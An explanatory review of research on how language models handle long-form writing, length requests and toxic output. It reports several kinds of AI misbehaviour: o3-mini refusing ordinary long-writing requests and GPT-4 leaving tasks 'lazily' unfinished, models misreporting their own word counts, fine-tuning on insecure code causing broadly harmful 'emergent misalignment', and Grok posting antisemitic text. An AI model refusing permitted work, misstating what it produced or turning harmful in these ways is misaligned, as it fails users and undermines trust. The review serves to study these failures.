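Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy, coherence and depth, and told it to ignore length. The prompts were 120 rewritten user requests, grouped by the number of words requested. AgentWrite handled only requests for 2,000 words or more, so its first two scores are the same as GPT-4o's.

| Quality score by words requested | Under 500 | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
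|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o with AgentWrite | 94.6 | 93.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| LongWriter-9B | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| LongWriter-9B with preference training | 88.2 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 81.6 |

LongWriter-9B is the version of GLM-4-9B trained on the long examples. The last row shows that model after another round of training on pairs of answers, including 4,000 pairs for long writing in which the preferred answer scored highest on quality and length combined.

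Scores fall gradually as requests get longer. The table is weaker evidence about long text than it seems, because GPT-4o's answers to the longest requests were mostly far too short. Its score fell by about eight points on those requests, and excessive length can't explain the drop. The judge may have marked the answers down for covering too little, or the tasks may have been harder. GPT-4o also graded its own answers in the first two rows.

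The researchers found that AgentWrite improved breadth and depth by about 5% but lowered coherence and clarity by about 2%. Its texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often included unrequested summaries. This is a natural result of writing in parts, since the model writes each part like a small essay.

To check whether the LongWriter models' texts were coherent, Bai and colleagues had two other models predict about 100 of them token by token. The predictions improved towards the end of the texts, and the researchers took this as a sign that later passages depend on earlier ones. They may be right, but repetition would also improve the predictions, because a sentence is easier to predict the second time it appears.

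Four human annotators also compared the models' answers. They preferred the preference-trained model to plain LongWriter-9B in 58% of cases and ranked it about level with GPT-4o, a much larger model.

### The "lazy" GPT-4

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. When they asked for a program, for example, it would write part of the code and leave comments telling them to fill in the rest. In December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on Twitter. It wrote that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the change wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix. In January 2024 it released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished.

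OpenAI's reply didn't settle whether the November version was itself less thorough than earlier ones, and the complaints can't settle it either. Some short answers happen by chance, and once people have heard that a model is lazy, they are more likely to notice and share short answers. A proper test would have run the same prompts many times on the old and new versions.

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) tried to measure laziness and two related failures in GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model. The complaints of 2023 were about other models, so the results can't confirm or refute those complaints.

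The laziness test used three prompts: a question about quantum mechanics in several parts, a request for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, and a request for a 1,000-word essay. In every reported case, the model left something out or stopped early. GPT-4o listed five challenges and wrote 326 words of the essay, while DeepSeek wrote 130. With an extra instruction to be as thorough as possible, GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712, so both models were able to write more. The same instruction didn't lengthen GPT-4o's list, which went from 299 words to 269.

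An essay of 1,000 words is well below both the output cap and the 2,000-word ceiling, so neither explains these results. Ma and Liu suggest that human raters rewarded short answers during training, but they didn't test this. It is also unclear how general the problem is, because GPT-4o usually came close to the requested length on the 36 prompts in Bai and colleagues' benchmark that asked for between 500 and 2,000 words. Ma and Liu used only three prompts. They also raised the temperature when they added the extra instruction, so the instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

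The other two failures were weaker than Ma and Liu had expected. One was that greedy decoding might miss a better answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. They gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle about two trains and compared the log-probability of its own answer (−32.8) with that of a reference solution they had written (−52.6). The model's answer was far more probable, so they found no sign of the problem.

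This is almost no evidence, because it comes from a single puzzle and a sum of log-probabilities falls as a text gets longer, whatever its quality. Ma and Liu also contradict themselves about the outcome. They describe the model's answer as correct in their results section, which would mean there was no better answer to miss, but call it wrong in their discussion.

In the remaining test, which was about forgetting, Ma and Liu gave the models 12 facts at the start of a conversation, then sent repeated messages with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right when they ended its run after 142 turns, and DeepSeek still had them right after 200.

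That is good evidence against the idea that models lose track of simple facts in any long chat. But the models often repeated the facts in their summaries, so a recent copy was usually nearby. At about 0.75 words per token, 142 such messages total between 76,000 and 151,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's window holds 128,000. If the original list dropped out of the window, the repeated copies would have hidden the loss. Remembering a name is also easier than following a complicated instruction for 200 turns.

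### Stop tokens as padding in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start from a fixed number of hidden tokens and reveal them in any order, so the user has to choose the maximum length in advance. If the answer is shorter than that, the model has to fill the remaining positions, and the way it is trained to do this can make its answers extremely short.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, found that current diffusion models use the stop token as this filler. Ordinary models also train on padded examples, but their training ignores the padding, so they learn only where the real answer ends. Diffusion models learn to predict the padding too. Since most training answers are much shorter than the maximum, the last positions nearly always contain stop tokens, and the model becomes almost certain that they belong there before it has generated any text.

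The usual decoding method makes this worse because it first reveals the tokens the model is most confident about, which include stop tokens at the end of the text. Each stop token makes another more likely in the positions before it, and the effect spreads backwards until little room is left for an answer.

As a result, giving the model more space makes its answers shorter. In one example, Kim and colleagues asked LLaDA, an open-weight diffusion model, for a short Python function. It wrote the function when it had room for 128 tokens, but with room for 1,024 it wrote only "Sure," followed by stop tokens.

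Their remedy is to use one stop token at the real end of the answer and fill the rest with a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. A single new padding token wouldn't help, because the model would become just as certain of that one. They trained two copies of LLaDA's base model on the same data, one with each kind of padding, and gave both room for 1,024 tokens:

| | Stop token as padding | Seven padding tokens |
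|---|---|---|
| Average answer length on MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.4 tokens | 285.7 tokens |
| Accuracy on MATH | 0.9% | 34.3% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 40.2% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on HumanEval (programming) | 20.7% | 40.2% |

Developers could already partially work around the problem by dividing the text into blocks and finishing each block before starting the next. With 16 blocks, the model with the old padding scored 76.5% on GSM8K and 41.5% on HumanEval, about as good as the new method, but only 25.7% on MATH. Another workaround is to lower the stop token's probability by hand. According to Kim and colleagues, models then often keep writing after the answer is complete and solve the same problem several times.

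## How well models keep to a requested length

Keeping to a requested length is a separate skill from writing at length. A model that can write 10,000 words may not write 1,000 when a user asks for 1,000. A program can test this skill by counting words. A user can ask for exactly 1,000 words, at most 1,000 or at least 1,000, and an 800-word answer meets only the second request.

### Scoring a length request

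*LIFEBench* (2025) covers all three forms. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues started with 360 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open-ended questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarize. They combined every prompt with each form of request and with ten lengths, which double from 16 words up to 8,192. That makes 360 × 3 × 10 = 10,800 instances. (In Chinese they count characters.)

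They first compute the length deviation, which is the error as a share of the requested length:

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

Averages of this number can mislead, because an answer twice as long as it should be (+100%) cancels out an empty one (−100%). Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a length score between 0 and 100. For exact requests the score is

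LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

Answers that are too short lose more points than answers that are too long, because a user can cut extra text but has to write missing text. For "at most" and "at least" requests, any answer that meets the limit scores 100.

If a model is asked for 1,000 words and writes 800, the deviation is (800 − 1,000) / 1,000 = −0.2 and the score is 100 × e^(−1), or 36.8. If it writes 1,200, the deviation is +0.2 and the score is 100 × e^(−0.4), or 67.0.

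| Request | Score for 800 words | Score for 1,200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 words | 36.8 | 67.0 |
| At most 1,000 words | 100 | 67.0 |
| At least 1,000 words | 36.8 | 100 |

The scale is strict, since an answer only 10% too short scores 61. (The paper gives a score of 22.3 for an answer 50% too long, but its formula gives 36.8. The lower figure would need a 3 in place of the 2.)

### From 16 words to 32,768

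On exact requests, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The table shows five of them.

| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
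| LongWriter (GLM-4-9B) | 35.6 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 37.4 |

No model scored as high as 40 on requests for 8,192 words. GPT-4o's sudden drop in score is consistent with the ceiling on output length that Bai and colleagues found. Its average deviations imply that it wrote about 1,400 words whether the request was for at least 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192.

LongWriter, which Bai and colleagues trained on long answers, beat the standard chat version of GLM-4-9B by 32 points when asked for 8,192 words. But it did worse than that version at five of the seven lengths up to 1,024 words, so the training made its answers longer without making it much better at keeping to the requested length.

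High scores on "at most" requests are weak evidence that a model can control its length when the limit is this high, because a model that never writes more than 1,400 words can't exceed a limit of 4,096. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro averaged 99.9 on "at most" requests but 48.7 on requests for an exact length.

The wording of the request had a large effect on o3-mini. It declined or gave only a partial answer nearly half the time when asked for exactly 8,192 words, usually refusing outright. When asked for at least 8,192 words, it fell short by only 12% on average and scored 76.2, the best result of any model, so it was clearly able to write that much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training taught OpenAI's models to turn down requests for long texts, though they also saw refusals from a base model.

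As the requested length increased further, o3-mini wrote less, although its output cap was 100,000 tokens. It averaged about 7,200 words when asked for at least 8,192, about 4,600 when asked for 16,384 and about 1,000 when asked for 32,768.

To compare models with their makers' claims, Zhang and colleagues asked each one for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly as much as its output cap allowed if that was less. They removed answers with repeated content and looked at the longest tenth of the rest. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the target even in these longest answers. The Qwen models had an easier target because their caps were about 8,000 tokens. Of the models that missed, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models were limited by their caps, and the rest stopped far below theirs.

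The length at which accuracy falls depends on the test. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that most models were reasonably accurate on stories of up to about 10,000 tokens and fell short on longer ones. Its prompts also asked for a set number of sections, which may have given the models a plan to follow.

### The right length with the wrong content

A model can reach a word count by repeating itself. When GPT-4o graded the LIFEBench answers out of ten, with instructions to ignore length, most models' scores at 8,192 words were less than a point below their best. But several open-weight models sometimes wrote more than 8,192 words, and *LIFEBench* reports that these texts were often meaningless repetition.

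A fair test has to measure length and content separately. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of story writing, hides the requested length from the model judges and has a program check the length. Another approach is to put facts in the prompt that the text must contain, then check whether they appear.

In *LongGenBench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) asked models for texts with many numbered parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a design for a 100-floor skyscraper. Each prompt also specified what certain parts had to contain. The skyscraper might need a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th up. The shorter tasks required about 16,000 tokens and the longer ones about 32,000.

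The table shows results for the shorter tasks, in percent. The middle column covers only the requirements for parts the model wrote, while the last column covers all requirements.

| Model | Parts written | Requirements met, in parts written | Requirements met, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 42.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 | 23.4 | 22.0 |

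GPT-4o mini wrote nearly every floor and diary entry but met only a third of the requirements, and no other model did better overall. GPT-4o was more accurate in the parts it wrote, but it often gave only a few examples when the full answer would be long. On the longer tasks, Qwen2-72B wrote 66% of the parts and met 22% of the requirements.

Accuracy declined within each text after about 4,000 tokens. Models had the most trouble with recurring requirements, such as a garden on every tenth floor. Wu, Hee and colleagues also found significant repetition in about 45% of long outputs, and some invented San Francisco diaries recorded warm weather into December. Users may see less repetition, because the team used greedy decoding, which tends to produce repetitive text.

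Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, used more realistic tasks with answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They decided which facts a correct answer would contain, then built the prompt and source material around them. In one task the model writes a biography from a list of facts, and in another it writes a report on a table of sales, answering set questions. *LongWeave* has seven tasks, with 200 examples at each of four lengths. Most task scores combine several measures using the harmonic mean, so a fluent report with wrong figures gets a low score.

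DeepSeek-R1 had the best average of the 23 models, at 54.6 out of 100. Its score fell from 63.9 on the shortest answers to 42.3 on the longest, and GPT-4o's fell from 56.2 to 25.0. Part of the drop comes from the extra work in the longer versions, which have more sales records to analyse and more facts to include. The type of task mattered even more than length. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.7 for putting shuffled paragraphs in order and 19.6 for simulating a simple machine step by step, which required tracking a changing state.

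Xiao, Huang and colleagues also classified 1,233 failures by Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. In 30%, the most common type, the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. In 17%, it never finished its reasoning, which left too little room for the answer. Wrong length accounted for 12% and repetition for 1%, so a program that checked only for those two would have missed most failures.

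### Why models lose count

A language model has no built-in word counter, so it has to estimate how much it has written from the text itself. It receives that text as tokens, and a word can be one token or several.

In one LIFEBench test, models had to end each answer with its true word count. Most reported a number closer to the requested length than to the real one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested length even when its answer was a different length. The models may have been repeating the number in the prompt, so this test doesn't reliably measure their ability to count.

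Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested counting more directly. They asked three small models to estimate the lengths of 1,000 summaries the models had written earlier. The errors grew with text length, even though the targets were only 100 to 400 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B did better with words than with tokens, both at estimating length and at keeping to limits. Scores therefore depend on the unit. *Length Value Model* (2026) sets LIFEBench's targets in tokens and warns against comparing its results with the original LIFEBench results.

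Reasoning models can try to count words in their written reasoning. In one LIFEBench example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to expand a short story to exactly 16 words. It numbered the words of several drafts, used 466 words of reasoning and got the length right. For a 1,024-word version, it wrote 5,910 words of reasoning and concluded that its draft had exactly 1,024 words, but it produced 1,088. It had made small counting errors, such as counting the five words "Sarah and I exchanged glances" as six. These are selected examples, and the model's average score on 16-word requests was only 58.

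Miscounting is a good explanation for answers that miss the requested length by 10% or 20%, but GPT-4o wrote roughly 1,100 words when asked for exactly 8,192. An error that large more likely comes from stopping habits that models learn in training.

### Teaching a model to count

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained small models to estimate their own output length. Several of them had also worked on LIFEBench. Their method combines two kinds of training. In the first, the model answers prompts with exact length requests of 10 to 4,000 words, and a program gives each answer a reward that depends only on its length:

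reward = max(0, 1 − |LD|)

An answer 20% too long or too short scores 0.8. In the second exercise, the model sees one of its own answers followed by a question about its word count, and learns to give the true count. This exercise can also use failed answers, since an 800-word reply to a 1,000-word request is still a correct example of an 800-word text. The counting exercise has the most weight at the start of training, and its weight falls to zero by the end.

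The table compares the original models with versions trained on the length reward alone and versions trained with the full method. The LIFEBench scores cover only targets below 4,000 words. GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, shows whether the training harmed other abilities.

| Model | LIFEBench, original | LIFEBench, reward only | LIFEBench, LARFT | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
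| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 77.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 74.5 |

Zhang, Du and colleagues report an average gain of 20.9 points across three length benchmarks. On LIFEBench the average gain was about 27 points, 18 of which came from the reward alone. Training on the counting exercise alone hardly changed how well the models kept to a requested length, so being able to count doesn't help until a model also learns to use the count.

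Scores on four general tests fell by a reported average of 1.45 points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost eight points in mathematics. The paper's text nevertheless gives 2.02 points as the largest drop on three of the tests, including GSM8K. The reward probably caused the loss in mathematics, because the version trained without the counting exercise lost just as much.

### Supplying a running count

Xiao, Wang and colleagues used a separate program to do the counting. At the end of each sentence, the program pauses the model, inserts a short note with the number of words or tokens so far, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the notes mean. The method needs no training.

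When Qwen3-8B summarized government reports, its average length error fell from 61 words to 21, and the share of summaries within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. When the requested length was a number of sentences, it matched that number exactly 79% of the time, up from 36%. The model judge's quality scores barely changed on this task.

The smaller Qwen3-4B benefited less. With token targets, more of its summaries came within 10 tokens of the target, but its average error rose slightly, from 58 to 61 tokens. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-8B sometimes kept writing to reach its token target at the expense of the answer, and its quality score fell from 7.8 to 6.8 out of 10. Further training on answers that included the notes raised the score to 8.0, with an average error of 16 tokens, compared with 60 originally.

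Keeping a running count also slows generation. Counting takes almost no time, but providers generate many users' answers together in batches, and frequent pauses disrupt this. The experiments only tested targets of up to 400 words, so they don't show whether a running count would help with an 8,000-word report.

### Newer models

These benchmarks tested older models. LongGenBench used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest ones in LIFEBench and LongWeave date from the first half of 2025. More recent results measure how much models can write and whether they stay within an upper limit, but not how closely they match an exact length.

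Newer models can write longer texts. For *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), researchers had GPT models write very long texts in several parts. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, compared with 28,000 characters for GPT-4o mini.

*MA-Bench* (2026), an October test of operational planning, cut off each model's brief at 3,000 words and recorded its original length. GPT-5.4 averaged 5,898 words without the limit and 2,111 with it, which suggests the prompt told models about the limit.

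| Model | Average words | Briefs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

(Claude Fable 5.1's average is below 3,000 probably because a content filter ended nine of its briefs.)

These errors are the opposite of most of those in LIFEBench, where nearly every model stayed within limits of more than 2,000 words, often because it wouldn't have written that much anyway. Models now readily write 5,000 words, and some of the strongest fail to stay within an upper limit. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which averaged 4,922 words at its low reasoning setting and 5,453 at its high one, and hit the limit every time at both.

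## Where toxic text comes from

A model learns toxic language during pretraining, before instruction tuning, because the text it learns to predict includes insults, slurs and threats. Tuning makes such language much less likely, but the model can still write it, and a change in its training or instructions can bring it back.

Most of the studies below measure toxicity with Perspective API, a Google classifier that some news sites use to moderate comments. It scores each text from 0 to 1 by estimating how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. A text usually counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. The classifier makes mistakes, so rates based on it are approximate.

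### Toxic pages in the training data

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored the toxicity of the roughly 8 million documents that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. OpenAI had collected them from links on Reddit, leaving out a list of sexually explicit or otherwise offensive forums. Even so, 4.3% of the documents were toxic. Reddit users had posted at least 63,000 of them to forums that the site has since banned or restricted.

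A base model imitates its training text, so it can write something toxic without a toxic prompt. When GPT-2 wrote 25 short texts with no prompt, at least one was toxic 33% of the time. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, reached high toxicity scores in fewer texts than GPT-2. Researchers found a lot of toxic language in those books too, so the web isn't the only source.

### Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

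For their main experiment, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training data, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The researchers summarized the scores with two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst continuation for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.
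- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic.

Here is a made-up example with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.12 + 0.45) / 3, or about 0.40. Only prompt A has a continuation that scores at least 0.5, so the toxicity probability is 1/3, even though just one of the 12 continuations is toxic. Toxicity probability works like pass@k, except that a toxic text counts as the "success". Both toxicity measures rise as the model writes more continuations.

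The results for OpenAI's first three GPT models, all of them base models, were:

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |

About half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, but the share of continuations that were toxic could be much smaller. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky, a toxicity rate of only 2.6% would be enough for 48% of prompts to get at least one toxic continuation from GPT-2 in 25 tries, since 1 − 0.974^25 ≈ 0.48. The true rate is probably higher than 2.6%, because some prompts are riskier than others.

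The non-toxic prompts were also riskier than ordinary harmless text. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were, because the offensive part was often in the second half. More than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore have come from toxic sentences. A model that continues such a sentence in a typical way will sometimes write something offensive.

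Some prompts made every model write something highly toxic. The harmless-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". On the web, that phrase commonly ends with a vulgar word, so a base model gives that word a substantial probability.

#### Changing the training text

To test whether training text affects toxicity, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on either non-toxic or toxic web documents. On non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% after non-toxic training and rose to 77% after toxic training. This is good evidence that training text is a cause of toxicity. The 23% that remained suggests later training doesn't fully undo what a model has already learned.

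Blocking a list of swear words and slurs was much less effective, lowering the figure only to 43%. The lowest figure, 17%, came from a method that uses a second classifier to steer the model as it writes. But that method was slow, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. With 10, the original GPT-2 could have scored as low as 23%, so the method's advantage may be much smaller than it looks.

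Gehman and colleagues also report that a model "trained on just Wikipedia" was nearly as toxic as the others when it had a prompt. By their own description, however, this model was CTRL, the same network that produced their web-text results. They had only added a label to make it write in the style of Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about whether clean training text reduces toxicity.

### What tuning changed

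The models in that experiment had no instruction or preference tuning. When OpenAI tuned GPT-4, a copy of GPT-4 provided part of the reward by using a written set of rules to sort responses into categories such as a good refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. GPT-4 earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 wrote toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

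Those two percentages appear to be shares of all continuations, so they can't be compared with the toxicity probabilities above. They also don't isolate the effect of tuning, because GPT-3.5 was tuned too.

Comparing a base model with a tuned version of the same model is more informative. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) makes this comparison for two small open-weight models. The table also includes GPT-3 and GPT-4 results from *DecodingTrust* (2023), which assessed OpenAI's models on the same benchmark.

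| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

(Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu define their percentage as an average toxicity score. That can't be right, because Llama's 98.8% is higher than the 0.84 they give as its maximum. It is more likely a share of toxic outputs.)

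In each pair, the tuned model rarely wrote toxic text after a non-toxic prompt but still did so often after a toxic one. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in its size and training data as well as its tuning, so the Llama and Mistral pairs are better evidence of what tuning does.

### Sixty-two models in 17 languages

Most of this work was in English. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, collected 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. They split whole documents in half, rather than single sentences, so their prompts averaged about 400 tokens. They tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language and generated ten continuations of each prompt.

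They mainly report average toxicity, the mean score of all continuations. In the made-up example above, it would be 0.19, less than half the expected maximum. A tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 had the lowest average, 0.078, and a base model called Pythia had the highest, 0.328.

Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and tuned models scored clearly lower. Models with only instruction tuning did about as well as those with preference tuning. Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same preference data with different algorithms and found that the algorithm made almost no difference. They suggest that the data matters more.

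Tuning also made models less likely to copy the tone of a prompt. The correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65 in base models. In preference-tuned models, it was 0.49 overall and only 0.16 for highly toxic prompts.

Jain and colleagues conclude that models are more toxic in languages with less training text available. Results from six multilingual models partly support this. All six had their highest average toxicity in the group of languages with the fewest resources, but three were less toxic in the middle group than in the best-resourced one. The differences could also be small. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.197 in the best-resourced group and 0.216 in the worst. Perspective API doesn't cover languages with very little text online, where the problem could be worse.

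Differences in output length make the models harder to compare. The smallest version of Bloomz, an open-weight model, had the lowest average toxicity of the six, but its continuations were about 96 characters long, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that its short, poor-quality answers partly explain the low score.

They also state that toxicity increases with model size, but this is true only within one family of base models. Pythia models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) were more toxic than the smallest Pythia model, which had 70 million, though the increase levelled off at about 2.8 billion. Across all the base models, the correlation between size and toxicity was 0.015, which is practically zero. Tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

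Prompts from WildChat, a log of real users' conversations with chatbots, led to less toxic text than these web documents did. People usually make requests of a chatbot instead of giving it half a web page to finish, and developers tune models for those requests. Continuation tests are therefore a poor way to estimate how often users will see toxic text, though they are useful for finding what a model has learned from the web.

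### Harmful output in 2026

Developers now publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The main harm tests in these cards measure whether a model helps with harmful requests rather than whether its language is toxic. A model that gave polite, accurate instructions for a crime would fail such a test, but its response could have a toxicity score close to zero.

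Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers requests in seven languages and 16 areas of the company's usage policy. For harmful requests, it gives the share of responses that didn't help with the harm. The table shows the remainder (the share that did help) and how often each model refused harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects. "API" means the model without a system prompt, and "app" means the Claude.ai chat service with its usual system prompt.

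| Model | Helped with harmful request, API | Helped with harmful request, app | Refused harmless request, API | Refused harmless request, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |

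(Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 in the app.)

Fable 5.1 did worst on harmful requests through the API. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but gave related practical details, framed as harm reduction. Anthropic grades strictly, so it counted many responses as harmful even though they discouraged drug use.

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses by a factor of 11. All these tests ran without the separate filters that Anthropic adds to its products, so users should see lower rates than those in the table. The company announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, so the figures are one version old.

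Anthropic's reviewers found that in longer conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Rates measured on single requests do not capture these failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) instead reports a "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that the company's safety policies don't prohibit. The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Astra matched or beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of the main text-based tests.

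The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models, because a set of deliberately hard cases will produce more failures than a broader set. They also can't be compared with GPT-4's 0.73%, because Fable 5.1's 5.33% is a share of responses to harmful requests, while GPT-4's figure comes from prompts that were the beginnings of sentences from the web, many of them harmless.

### How the behaviour can return

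Adversarial prompts raise the rate of toxic and harmful output, even in tuned models. Toxic behaviour can also return when someone trains a model further or changes its instructions.

#### Training on insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who further trained GPT-4o and other tuned models on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba.

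The control experiments are evidence against the explanation that any further training wears away a model's safety training. Models trained on secure code didn't become harmful, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The same kind of flawed code therefore had different effects depending on why the assistant seemed to be writing it.

These results fit the idea that the model learns what sort of character would write such code. An assistant that gives a user vulnerable code without saying so is either careless or malicious, while a teacher who shows students a vulnerability is neither. A model that learns to act like the careless or malicious assistant may behave the same way on other subjects.

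OpenAI researchers reported evidence for this explanation in June 2025. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training of this kind, using a method that splits the activity into separate features. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature.

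They then changed the feature's strength directly. Increasing it made a normal model give harmful answers, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects behaviour. The feature also connects the problem to the original training text, which would have contained such characters. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to largely reverse the misalignment.

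#### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on the social network X, in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologized. It said the cause was an update to the code that prepares Grok's input, not the underlying language model.

According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The update had brought back old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

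This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. Models tend to continue in the tone of their prompt, and tuning only weakens that tendency. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful post would strengthen it again. In Anthropic's results, a system prompt with safety instructions had the opposite effect, making harmful responses much rarer.

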